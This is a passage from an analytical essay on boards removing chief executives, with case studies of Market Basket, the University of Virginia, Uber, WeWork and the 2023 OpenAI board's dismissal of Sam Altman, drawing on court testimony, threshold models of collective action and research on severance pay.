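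In April 2024 Collins privately graded Demoulas, giving him an A for managing the business, a B for payments to shareholders and a D for handling the family and succession. Hachigian listed the board's options, which included doing nothing and replacing Demoulas immediately. He thought immediate replacement might badly disrupt the business but carried a "lower risk than doing this later", because the sisters would never accept Demoulas's children as successors and a fight was coming anyway.

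That August the board gave Demoulas five written requests. It wanted budgets, a vote on building projects above $10 million, other executives at its meetings, and a successor from outside the family's next generation. It also asked the company not to celebrate the 2014 walkout. Demoulas's publicists were already preparing a media campaign for the tenth anniversary, and he did nothing to stop it. In January 2025 he asked each director in turn whether they would fire him despite the company's results. Hachigian and Collins said they might.

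### Suspension before dismissal

The three outsiders then began to prepare. Hachigian sounded out a possible interim chief executive, and he and Collins asked a recently retired company executive, who doubted it, whether staff would walk out if anything happened to Demoulas. Unlike Allegro's directors, they acted with a former insider's estimate of *p*, the chance that others would follow the leader out.

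In April they heard from two people that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to "choose sides". They also learned that he had paid staff $15 million in bonuses without telling the board. The bonuses, about $500 each if shared equally among 30,000 people, were to thank staff for 2014.

The directors hired lawyers and three public relations firms. They also formed an executive committee that excluded Bill Shea, an old ally of Demoulas and by then the only other director, because they expected him to tell Demoulas everything. On 28 May they suspended Demoulas on full pay, along with his two chief lieutenants, his two children and his brother-in-law. The committee publicly gave as its reason that the group had been preparing a work stoppage, according to WBUR's *Market Basket board places CEO Arthur T. Demoulas and 5 others* (2025).

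The evidence for this was thin when the directors acted. Hachigian later admitted that he had not checked the reports, and one of them came from Frances's son Michael, an executive who might gain from his uncle's removal. The law firm Quinn Emanuel then investigated, interviewing 24 current and former employees, and concluded that Demoulas had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" plans for a walkout and boycott if the board dismissed him. The firm was also the directors' counsel. But several employees told it that the lieutenants had encouraged a walkout, and Demoulas refused in his interview to condemn a boycott.

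Demoulas fought the suspension in public. His spokeswoman's firm set up a website that published the directors' and sisters' contact details, and some of them received death threats. The two lieutenants, Joseph Schmidt and Tom Gordon, visited more than 25 company sites to rally staff, although the board had barred them from company property. The board fired both in July and obtained an injunction to keep them out. In August a Boston Globe column called for a boycott, and Demoulas's campaign promoted it.

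No revolt on the scale of 2014 followed. On 9 September, after mediation failed, the three outsiders voted unanimously to dismiss Demoulas. By then he had been away from the business for 15 weeks, and his absence had become normal. Don Mulligan, the long-serving chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.

### The court's ruling and the company in 2026

The directors asked the Court of Chancery to confirm the dismissal, and Demoulas countersued to get his job back. WBUR (2025) reported that he accused his sisters of pushing him out to increase payments to shareholders, including themselves. By the December trial, he no longer disputed that the board had followed the legal steps, but he argued that the directors had acted in bad faith to serve his sisters rather than the company.

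Laster ruled for the board on 20 April 2026. Under the business judgment rule, a court leaves a decision alone if the directors were independent, informed and honest and the decision was rational. To overcome the rule, Demoulas had to show that at least two of the three directors lacked one of these qualities, and he did not. Laster accepted that Demoulas was a good operator and that poor results had not caused the dismissal. But a chief executive must also work with the board and the owners, and the directors could reasonably fear another family war. They could also exclude Shea from the committee because they had a rational basis for expecting him to pass on what he heard. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a law firm's memo on the case, concludes that careful process often decides such disputes and that strong financial results do not protect a chief executive.

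In his ruling, Laster wrote that only time would tell whether the directors had chosen well, and that nobody would ever know whether another path might have been better.

Demoulas decided not to appeal, though his spokeswoman said he would keep trying to put things right. He still owns more than a quarter of the company. Mulligan retired days after the ruling, and Chuck Casassa, who had started as a bagger at 14, became president. Mass Market Retailers' *Market Basket names Chuck Casassa president* noted that the company named no new chief executive.

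Laster found that the company had performed well since the dismissal. U.S. News & World Report ranked it the best private consumer products company to work for in 2026–27, according to Boston 25 News' *Tewksbury-based Market Basket receives prestigious recognition*. Shoppers interviewed after the ruling told Boston 25 News that they felt sorry for Demoulas but liked the prices (*Longtime Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas’ ousting was valid, judge rules*). Those prices have been rising, and NHPR's *Market Basket board had authority to remove Artie T. Demoulas, judge rules* (2026) suggests new leadership, inflation and tariffs as possible causes. Much of the chain's reputation dates from Demoulas's time, and a year is too short to show whether his successors can maintain it.

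### What changed between the two dismissals

| | 2014 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners behind the board | Cousins with 50.5% | Sisters with 61.2% |
| Owners behind Demoulas | His branch, with 49.5% | Himself, with 28.4% |
| His senior allies | Still in their jobs | Suspended with him |
| First step | Dismissal | Paid suspension |
| Replacement | Two outsiders | The chief financial officer |
| Main reason given in public | Withholding information from the board | Planning a work stoppage |

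Ownership probably mattered most, because it determined whether a walkout could succeed. In 2014 the workers were supporting a man whose family already owned almost half the company and could raise the money to buy the rest. In 2025 he would have had to buy out his sisters. Collins had valued the company at $4.8 billion or more, which would make their shares worth about $2.9 billion, and the board repeatedly said the company was not for sale. Workers who walked out would have risked their jobs for an outcome nobody could bring about.

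The board's stated reason may also have discouraged a stoppage. Because the board had accused Demoulas's circle of planning one, any stoppage would have looked like proof. The earlier complaint about withheld information gave staff no such reason to hold back.

These changes occurred together, so two cases cannot show how much each contributed. But the suspension of Demoulas's allies deserves a closer look, because a board can take that step regardless of who owns the shares.

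### How a staff revolt starts

A walkout is a coordination problem, because each employee's best choice depends on what the others do. An employee who walks out alone will probably lose the job and change nothing, while one who joins thousands of others runs little risk and may win.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must have joined before that person will. If *n* people have joined, everyone with a threshold of *n* or less joins next, and the process stops when nobody new joins.

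In his best-known example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person acts alone, the second follows, then the third, until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still act, but nobody would follow. The two groups hold almost identical opinions, so a board could not tell from a survey of staff morale which of them it employs.

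Suppose the board of the first company suspends the person with a threshold of 0. The other 99 have thresholds from 1 to 99, so nobody walks out. But if the suspension also makes people angry enough to lower everyone's threshold by one, the remaining thresholds run from 0 to 98, and all 99 walk out.

The treatment of Demoulas's allies may explain why protests grew in 2014 but not in 2025. In July 2014, with protests already under way, the company fired eight employees who had helped organise them, and the protests grew. In 2025 the board put Demoulas's lieutenants on paid leave before any protest had started, and described the leave as temporary while lawyers investigated. That gave staff less to be angry about and left nobody at work who was senior enough to start a protest.

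Everyone notices when a manager leaves, and a single store manager can stop a whole shift from working by locking the doors. The reports about store managers therefore worried the directors more than general grumbling would have.

Public signatures work the same way, because they show each employee how many others have joined. Signing is also a smaller sacrifice than walking out. An organiser can collect names privately and publish them only when there are hundreds, so nobody has to be the first to sign publicly. Employees used signatures to ask for a leader's return at Uber in 2017 and at OpenAI in 2023.

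### Loyalty, self-interest and peer pressure

The number of people who walk out or sign is weak evidence of their motives. Some act out of loyalty and would do the same if no colleague could see them. Others expect better pay or safer jobs under the old leader. Still others join because they would find it hard to face their colleagues otherwise, and they might vote the other way in a secret ballot.

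Loyalty, self-interest and peer pressure probably all contributed to the 2014 stoppage. Many employees admired Demoulas, who put staff and customers ahead of shareholders, by Schmidt's account in GBH's *Without Artie T, Market Basket executives fear a culture shift* (2025). They also had money at stake, because the company shared its profits with them and many feared that his cousins would drain or sell it. And a worker at a warehouse where nearly everyone had stopped work would have needed some courage to continue.

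A board needs to know whether employees are acting out of self-interest, peer pressure or loyalty, because each motive calls for a different response. Promises about pay can address self-interest, and in 2026 Market Basket's board was still publicly promising profit sharing and low prices. Peer pressure weakens when the people applying it lose access to the workplace, but neither measure weakens loyalty. The quiet among employees in 2025 therefore suggests that self-interest and peer pressure accounted for much of the protest in 2014. However, thousands of loyal employees might also have stayed quiet because they had concluded that they could not win.

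### The University of Virginia, 2012

Market Basket's workers had a buyer on their side, but staff and students at the University of Virginia got a dismissal reversed in 16 days without a buyer or a rival employer.

As rector of the university, Helen Dragas chaired its governing board, the Board of Visitors. In June 2012 she and the vice rector, Mark Kington, told the president, Teresa Sullivan, that they had enough support on the board to remove her. Dragas had gathered this support in private conversations, and the full board had not met to vote. Sullivan agreed to resign. The university announced her departure on 10 June, citing a "philosophical difference of opinion" that few people on campus had known about.

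The Faculty Senate declared no confidence in the board. Crowds gathered on the university's central lawn, deans called for Sullivan's return, and donors threatened to withhold gifts. The board still named Carl Zeithaml, dean of the university's commerce school, as interim president. Three days later he suspended his acceptance of the post. The same day Virginia's governor, Bob McDonnell, told the board to settle the matter by 26 June or he would ask every member to resign. On the 26th the board, including Dragas, voted unanimously to reinstate Sullivan.

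A few professors talked of leaving, but no other university was trying to hire the faculty as a group, and Sullivan had no company to take them to. The protesters objected mainly that the board had acted in secret, without a meeting, and for reasons it would not explain. They considered the decision illegitimate, meaning that it did not deserve to be accepted, whether or not the board had the legal power to make it. Tenured professors were also well placed to protest first, because a university cannot easily fire them for it, so many of them had low thresholds in Granovetter's terms.

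Legitimacy was enough to start this revolt and spread it. It is less clear that the revolt could have succeeded on legitimacy alone, since the donors controlled money and the governor appointed the board's members. But the donors and the governor had no quarrel of their own with Dragas before the campus revolted against her decision, so their pressure came from the same objection.

Market Basket's directors gave Demoulas their written list nine months before they suspended him, whereas Dragas published a detailed list of the university's problems on 21 June, 11 days after announcing Sullivan's departure.

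## Uber, 2017, and WeWork, 2019: bargaining out founders who held the votes

At Uber, the ride-hailing company, and WeWork, which rents out shared offices, the founders had enough power to replace directors who dismissed them, but investors got both men out anyway. Travis Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in June 2017 after a day of pressure, but he stayed on the board, and the fight over control lasted until January 2018. Adam Neumann gave up control of WeWork in October 2019 for a package that newspapers valued at up to $1.7 billion.

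### Kalanick's resignation

According to Axios' *Uber after Travis*, Kalanick controlled the board as long as he had the support of Garrett Camp, his co-founder and Uber's chairman, and Ryan Graves, its first employee. The directors could have voted him out, but the three men could then have effectively dissolved the board.

In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, wrote publicly about sexual harassment at the company. Uber also faced a trade-secrets lawsuit from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car business, and a criminal investigation into software that helped drivers evade the authorities. Kalanick knew far more about Uber than the people supervising him. A Bloomberg report reprinted by TechCentral describes how tightly the company controlled information and how he stalled on appointments that might have weakened him. Uber had lacked a chief financial officer for more than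 two years.

The directors first tried to curb Kalanick's power without dismissing him. At a meeting in June, two days after his mother's funeral, they decided to remove his closest lieutenant, Emil Michael, and give Kalanick a smaller role as chief executive. Kalanick then went on indefinite leave and left 14 executives in charge. Bill Gurley, who represented the venture capital firm Benchmark on the board, thought this was not enough and spent the following weekend collecting signatures from other large investors.

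On 20 June two of Gurley's partners delivered a letter to Kalanick at a Chicago hotel. Benchmark, First Round Capital, Menlo Ventures, Lowercase Capital and Fidelity Investments had signed it, and said they held about 40% of Uber's votes and 28% of its stock. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduces the letter in full. The investors wanted Kalanick to resign immediately and permanently, to give independent directors two of the three board seats he controlled, to support a board-led search for his successor, and to let Uber hire a chief financial officer at once.

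Kalanick could have refused, since the investors demanding his resignation held only 40% of the votes. But they threatened to make their demand public, Mike Isaac, the New York Times reporter who broke the story, said in WFAE's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick Resigns* (2017). Kalanick's representatives spent hours looking for a compromise, and at about 11:30 that night he drafted his resignation, according to the Deccan Herald.

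Nobody outside the negotiations knows exactly why Kalanick gave way. Axios suggested that he may have realised how hard it would be to recruit and raise money after such a public vote of no confidence, or that Camp or Graves may have deserted him. Kalanick mentioned his bereavement and said he did not want Uber to be "distracted with another fight". These reasons could all be true. As far as Axios knew, he had never sold a share, so a public battle that damaged Uber would have cost him a great deal of money even if he won.

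Kalanick has since become less conciliatory. *Travis Kalanick is back* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in recent interviews he has stood by every decision he made at Uber and blamed his removal on "extreme wokeness". Some younger founders compare him to Steve Jobs.

### The petition for his return

Within days, more than 1,000 employees had asked the board to bring Kalanick back "in an operational role", according to Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return*. They signed by logging in to a shared document with their company credentials. Axios estimated they were nearly 10% of the staff. The Next Web's *What culture problem?* (2017) put the number at 1,100, about 8% of the 14,000 employees mentioned in the investors' letter.

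The board did not reinstate Kalanick. Most employees had not signed the petition, and it carried no threat to stop work or leave for a competitor, so the directors could turn it down without losing much. Reinstating him would have restarted the fight with the five investors. The staff also had mixed feelings about him, because the complaints against him included the way Uber treated its employees. And he had publicly accepted the request to resign, which made it harder to rally people against the decision.

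### Ten weeks without a chief executive

Uber had no successor ready when Kalanick resigned. The 14 executives who had run the company since he went on leave continued to do so for about ten weeks, until the board chose Dara Khosrowshahi, the head of the travel company Expedia, at the end of August. Daily operations therefore changed little, but a committee of equals could not easily settle Uber's strategy, and the company was also looking for a chief operating officer and a chief financial officer.

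Kalanick was still a director after he resigned as chief executive. In 2016 the board had created three new seats and let him fill them. He now took one himself and left the other two empty, so he could still add allies to the board that was choosing his successor.

Benchmark sued Kalanick on 10 August. It claimed that he had obtained its consent to the three board seats by hiding his "gross mismanagement" of Uber, and that he meant to pack the board with supporters. According to Fortune (2017), Kalanick replied that Benchmark had carried out its plan against him at the "most shameful" of times, just after his mother's death. Another Fortune (2017) report said Benchmark had told Uber's staff in a letter that it had warned him a month earlier to stay out of the company's daily business or be sued.

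The investors were divided. Two of them, Shervin Pishevar and Steve Russell, announced they would intervene against Benchmark (Meyer, 2017, *Uber Investors Vow to Intervene in Benchmark Lawsuit Against Travis Kalanick*). At the end of August the Delaware court sent the dispute to private arbitration, as Kalanick had wanted. A month later he filled both empty board seats without consulting the other directors.

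An investment by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, settled the dispute. SoftBank wanted to buy a large stake in Uber, and in October the board approved a package that tied the investment to two changes. Uber would give every share one vote and enlarge the board, which would reduce the weight of Kalanick's three seats. Benchmark agreed to drop its lawsuit once the investment went through, which it did in January 2018. The one-vote rule also reduced the voting power of Benchmark and its allies. They had 40% of the votes with 28% of the stock, so some of them must have held shares with extra votes too.

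In the deal, Kalanick sold almost a third of his shares for about $1.4 billion. Other shareholders could sell on the same terms, so the money was not severance, but the sale gave him a reason to want the investment to succeed. He sold the rest of his shares and left the board at the end of 2019.

### Neumann's votes and WeWork's cash

Neumann's position at WeWork was stronger because he did not need allies. In August 2019 WeWork filed its *S-1*, the document an American company must publish before selling shares on a stock exchange. Neumann's high-vote shares carried 20 votes each, against one for an ordinary share. In the filing, WeWork acknowledged that he could decide any shareholder vote, including the election of directors (Fortune, 2019).

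A founder with high-vote shares can control a company while owning little of it. If each of his shares carries *v* votes and everyone else's carry one, he has a majority once he owns more than this fraction of the shares:

1 ÷ (1 + *v*)

With 20 votes a share, he needs 4.8% of the company. With ten votes he needs 9.1%, and with three he needs 25%.

Investors also disliked the filing for financial reasons. WeWork had lost $1.9 billion in 2018 on revenue of $1.8 billion. SoftBank had invested at a valuation of $47 billion in January 2019, but by September the company expected to be worth as little as $15 billion. WeWork tried to rescue the offering by reducing Neumann's power. As Turner and Tan reported in *WeWork Cuts Power of Founder Adam Neumann* (2019), the company cut his votes per share from 20 to ten, barred his family from the board and let the directors choose any successor. The cut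 in votes made little practical difference, because ten votes a share still gave him a majority.

Neumann resigned as chief executive on 24 September, and two senior executives jointly replaced him. Six days later WeWork withdrew the offering. Press reports at the time said he had also agreed to cut his votes to three a share, which would have ended his majority. But Mint's *Former WeWork chief’s gargantuan exit package gets new sweetener* (2021), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, says he effectively remained in control, with ten votes a share and the chairmanship. The cut to three votes may not have taken effect before SoftBank stepped in.

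When the offering failed, WeWork lost the chance to raise about $3 billion from shareholders and to borrow $6 billion that banks had promised on condition that the offering succeeded. The company was running out of cash, and SoftBank, its largest investor, refused to put in more unless Neumann gave up control and his board seat.

### What Neumann was promised and what he received

In October 2019 SoftBank agreed to let an entity Neumann controlled sell $972 million of stock, to pay him a $185 million consulting fee and to refinance $500 million of his debts. Together these make up the widely reported total:

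972 + 185 + 500 = $1,657 million, or about $1.7 billion

The total is misleading because it combines a stock sale, a loan and a consulting fee. Neumann already owned the stock, and other investors could sell to SoftBank too. He had to repay the loan. Only the consulting fee was plainly a payment for leaving, although the chance to sell so much stock in a failing company was also valuable.

Some months later, SoftBank refused to buy the stock as agreed, saying WeWork had not met certain conditions, and stopped paying the fee. Neumann and other shareholders sued, and the two sides settled in early 2021, when SoftBank wanted to clear the way for another attempt to list WeWork on the stock market.

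| Item | Agreed in 2019 | Outcome by 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of stock to SoftBank | $972m | $578m |
| Consulting fee | $185m | $92.5m paid |
| Cash settlement | – | $106m, about $50m of it for his lawyers |
| Refinanced debt | $500m | $432m |
| Stock award | Gains above $19 a share | Shares worth about $245m in May 2021 |

Leaving out the loan and the stock award, Neumann's side received about $777 million:

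578 + 92.5 + 106 = 776.5

About $199 million of that was cash for something other than stock. Some later accounts, including BusinessLive's *Adam Neumann back to being a billionaire after WeWork’s metamorphosis* (2021) and Fortune (2024), give a higher figure because they count the whole consulting fee. The Wall Street Journal's breakdown is more convincing because it shows when SoftBank stopped paying. The stock award depended on WeWork's share price staying above $10, and the company filed for bankruptcy in November 2023.

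Conor Callahan, who studies severance at the University of Illinois Chicago, called the package more than generous but explained that SoftBank was paying Neumann to give up control. Employees had less to bargain with, and more than 90% of them held stock options that had become worthless at the new share price. WeWork later lowered the exercise price for remaining staff, but not for people who had already left.

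Neumann's promise not to compete expired in October 2023. He soon tried to buy WeWork out of bankruptcy with a $650 million bid, but the judge favoured a $450 million proposal from SoftBank and the software company Yardi, according to Fortune (2024).

### How the next round of money can remove a leader

A founder with controlling votes can decide who sits on the board, but he cannot make anyone invest. If the company needs money, whoever can supply it can demand that he leave in return. How well this works depends on what the founder would lose by refusing.

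Suppose, with invented numbers, that a founder owns 20% of a company. It will be worth 10 if he leaves and an investor puts in new money, and 2 if he stays and gets none. Being in charge is worth another 2 to him personally. His position is then

if he leaves: 20% × 10 = 2

if he stays: 20% × 2 + 2 = 2.4

He will leave for any payment above 0.4. The other shareholders' stake rises from 1.6 to 8 if he goes, so they would gain by paying him anything less than 6.4. The threat to withhold money has not removed him by itself, but it has reduced the payment he would accept to leave.

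Now suppose another investor would back the founder, and the company would be worth 9 with him in charge. Staying is worth 3.8 to him, so he needs a payment of 1.8 to leave. The others gain only 0.8 from his departure, so no deal is possible. A founder under this kind of pressure should therefore look for a second source of money. WeWork had one possibility, a loan that JPMorgan was trying to arrange, but its directors chose SoftBank.

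The investor's threat also has to be believable. SoftBank had already put billions of dollars into WeWork and would have lost much of it if the company had collapsed. Neumann knew this, which probably helped him get such a high price. The five Uber investors were threatening to make future fundraising harder, rather than to withhold a payment the company needed that week, and they risked their own reputations by doing so. As Axios noted, venture capitalists compete to invest in promising companies, and founders may avoid a firm known for removing chief executives. This may explain why investors so often wait to act until a company is in serious trouble.

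The same pressure can protect a leader. If the next round's investors want the chief executive to stay, directors who dismiss him may have to reverse their decision or run short of money. OpenAI's board faced this threat in 2023.

### What companies buy in a negotiated exit

Uber's investors got Kalanick's resignation quickly, but without an agreement about his board seats, and they spent the next seven months fighting over them. At WeWork, by contrast, SoftBank insisted on getting Neumann's votes and board seat at the outset and paid heavily for them.

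Most negotiated exits involve executives with far fewer votes. The company typically pays severance, often a multiple of salary and bonus, and may let executives keep shares they would otherwise forfeit. It may also give them an advisory title, which helps them leave with some dignity and gives the successor someone to ask about unfinished business, though many advisers do little work. Negotiating an advisory contract can also protect the board's decision in court, as it did at Allegro.

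In return, the executive usually signs a release, promising not to sue over the employment or its end. The company may give a matching release. Both sides often add a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise each other publicly. This makes it harder for a dismissed leader to campaign for a return as Demoulas did, but it can also keep shareholders and future employers from learning why the leader left. American securities rules forbid companies to use these agreements to stop people from reporting suspected violations to the regulator.

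Paying in instalments helps enforce the agreement, because the company can stop paying if the executive breaks it. It also puts the executive at risk. SoftBank stopped Neumann's instalments over a disagreement of its own, and he had to sue.

### Why pay someone who has failed?

A payment can make a dismissal worthwhile that would otherwise cost too much. In the test set out earlier, a 50% chance of losing 40 through departures was enough to make dismissal a mistake. Suppose the leader will help with the handover and keep quiet for a payment of 2, and that this reduces the chance to 2%. The expected cost falls from 21 to

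1 + 2 + 0.02 × 40 = 3.8

and, because the successor adds 5, the owners gain 1.2 from the change.

*Entrenchment and Severance Pay in Optimal Governance Structures* (Almazan and Suarez, 2003) makes a different argument, that under some conditions owners do best by combining some protection from dismissal with a large severance payment. Hard work now can make a chief executive more effective later, but the executive may never benefit from it if the board can bring in a replacement as soon as someone slightly better appears. Protection encourages that work but also makes a poor chief executive harder to remove, and severance gives that executive a reason to leave.

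The obvious objection is that a large payment for failure makes failure less frightening. Suppose success brings a chief executive 20, and hard work costs him 5 in effort but raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%. Without severance, working hard gains him

0.3 × 20 = 6

which is worth the effort. If he will receive 10 even when he fails, it gains him only

0.3 × (20 − 10) = 3

and he does better not to bother. Any severance above about 3.3 has this effect. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, in *Pay without Performance* (2004), add that directors sometimes pay departing executives more than their contracts require because it makes an unpleasant decision easier for the directors, who are spending shareholders' money.

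The data offer some support to both sides. Yermack (2006), in *Golden Handshakes*, examined 179 chief executives who left Fortune 500 companies. More than half received separation pay, and the average package was worth $5.4 million. Boards granted most of this money at the time of departure rather than under earlier employment contracts. That timing weakens Almazan and Suarez's argument, because a payment can encourage effort beforehand only if the chief executive expects it. It fits better with boards buying cooperation, or easing their own discomfort, once they have decided on a change. Share prices fell when companies disclosed the agreements, but only where the chief executive had left voluntarily.

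Goldman and Huang (2015) compared contracts with actual payments at S&P 500 companies in *Contractual Versus Actual Separation Pay Following CEO Turnover*. About 40% of departing chief executives received more than their contracts required, and the excess averaged roughly $8 million, more than twice a year's pay. They concluded that the extra pay mostly reflected power over the board when executives left voluntarily, but helped the company through the transition when they were forced out. Extra pay for a dismissed executive may therefore be easier to defend than extra pay for one who retires, even though it looks more like a reward for failure.

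## OpenAI, November 2023: five days from dismissal to reinstatement

Sam Altman had none of the voting power that protected Travis Kalanick and Adam Neumann. He testified that he was the only member of OpenAI's executive team without equity in the company. On 16 November 2023, four directors signed a document dismissing him, and they told him the next day. By 22 November he was chief executive again, and three of the four had left the board.

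Much of the evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, filed against the company and Altman in 2024. He claimed that they had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders and Microsoft, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). In July 2025 a magistrate judge agreed that the dismissal was relevant and ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about it, Eslinger (2025) reported in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*. Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, gave a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) that October. He and most of the other participants testified before a jury in April and May 2026, some on video.

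Sworn testimony is better evidence than the anonymous briefings of 2023, but the witnesses had interests. Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He also often answered that he did not remember. Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest, and OpenAI's wanted the directors to look careless. The text messages shown in court are more reliable evidence of what people knew and wanted at the time, because nobody wrote them for a jury.

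### Six directors and no owners

In 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the for-profit company that ran ChatGPT. Employees and investors, including Microsoft, had financial interests in that company, but only the nonprofit's directors chose the members of the nonprofit's board. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who became a director in 2018, testified that she had believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". She also testified that this structure needed executives who kept the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the structure protected the board's formal authority but did nothing to raise *E*, the chance that the board knew enough to use that authority.

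OpenAI's bylaws, adopted in January 2016, let a majority of the directors remove any director in writing, without warning or a meeting. Four of the six directors could therefore remove Altman and his ally Greg Brockman from the board, leaving only themselves. Delaware's usual rule requires written consent to be unanimous, which would have given Altman a veto.

Four signatures were enough only because the board had shrunk. Earlier in 2023 it had nine members, so removing a director took five votes. Then the investor Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left for separate reasons. The remaining six were Altman, Brockman (the chairman and president), Sutskever, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo (who ran the question-and-answer site Quora) and Helen Toner (an AI policy researcher). Sutskever testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least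 a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The directors had tried for months to fill the empty seats. In testimony published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Toner said that they discussed AI safety researchers such as Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience. She thought he was stalling and had contributed to the deadlock. The delay may have led to Altman's dismissal, because two new directors loyal to him would have made a board of eight and raised the majority to five, one more than his opponents had.

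### The case against Altman

*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reported Toner's testimony that the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever then discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who did not work for OpenAI. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots.

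Sutskever answered with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that he thought Altman should be dismissed. He also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. In September 2022 she had written a list of complaints for Altman that described constant panic, changing priorities and pressure to do everything at once. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Parts of Sutskever's memo were also about management. He faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting a demand from Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the competitor Anthropic, to run all of OpenAI's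 research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever himself considered the demand unfair. Calling such behaviour dishonest was sometimes a matter of interpretation. When OpenAI's lawyer asked what the lie had been in one episode, Sutskever answered that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

The independent directors had complaints of their own. McCauley agreed, when a lawyer put them to her, that six matters had contributed to the decision:

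- Altman's foot-dragging over adding an AI safety expert to the board;
- his claim that OpenAI's safety board had approved all three of a set of enhancements to GPT-4;
- his failure to disclose a test release of GPT-4 in India without a joint safety board review;
- his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release in November 2022;
- his claim that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board;
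- his claim that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need a safety review.

Toner also raised the issue of OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in other companies. She testified that D'Angelo began asking about the fund's structure after a conversation at a dinner, and that the directors then learned Altman owned it. Altman had served on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

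The evidence for these complaints varies in strength. The directors knew without Murati's help that Altman had not told them about ChatGPT, because Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. Zilis, who was still a director at the time, testified that the entire board had been extremely concerned about this, though she has children with Musk and was his side's witness. McCauley knew firsthand what she had and had not said about Toner. The evidence for the complaint about GPT-4 Turbo was much weaker, because it consisted of screenshots that Sutskever had got from Murati and had not checked with the lawyer concerned.

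Some of the directors also had reason to fear for their own seats. In April 2023 Altman had proposed that D'Angelo leave because of a conflict of interest, and Brockman supported this for a different reason. Toner thought they were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively. In October she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said in 2024 that Altman responded by lying to other directors to push her out, when they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Sutskever also objected to the paper. He testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and that he had supported Toner's removal at least once, though within weeks he and Toner both signed the document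 dismissing Altman.

Altman denied deceiving the board. "I feel badly for the misunderstandings," he testified, according to *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026). Under cross-examination he would not concede that the directors had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, Piedmont Exedra reported. He said he had held the startup fund temporarily because any executive with OpenAI equity would have faced adverse tax consequences, and that he had never received money from it (Lopatto and Field, 2026). This does not explain why the other directors had to find out for themselves that he held the fund.

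Both sides therefore agree that trust had broken down. They disagree about whether Altman intended to mislead anyone, but the directors did not have to prove that he did. A board that cannot rely on what its chief executive tells it has a serious reason to replace him, even if every false statement was a mistake.

### Why the directors acted in secret

Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

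The board had six members, so dismissing Altman took at least four votes, and he could have stopped it by winning over any one of the four directors who supported it. Toner said Altman had always been able to produce an innocuous explanation when the board raised a concern. Allegro's directors had feared what Eldon Klaassen might do if he found out about their plan to dismiss him, and OpenAI's directors also had to worry about losing the vote.

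But secrecy made it harder to check the evidence. Sutskever's memo named people the directors might want to talk to, but he could not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. He did not speak to Jason Kwon, although Altman had supposedly misreported Kwon's legal opinion on GPT-4 Turbo. He relied on Murati for a claim about how Altman had left Y Combinator, a start-up investor Altman used to run, and she was repeating what another executive had told her. He also took her word that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and never asked Brockman. When asked why, he said that it had not occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati.

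According to Field and Lopatto (2026), Toner also acknowledged that the board did not let Altman or Brockman give their side of the story, did not pull their personnel files, and did not consult Microsoft or any other investor or customer.

In his deposition, Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced in board matters. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand information should have led to further investigation. But when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo matter, he said no. He criticized how the directors had reached their decision but did not say they had been wrong about Altman.

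Directors who fear that an investigation will alert the chief executive can suspend him first and investigate while he is away, as Market Basket's directors did, instead of dismissing him without an investigation. The four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman might have been just as united in suspending him, and could then have questioned him, Murati and Kwon openly.

### Thursday to Monday

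On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed the document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, but Murati would not defend the decision.

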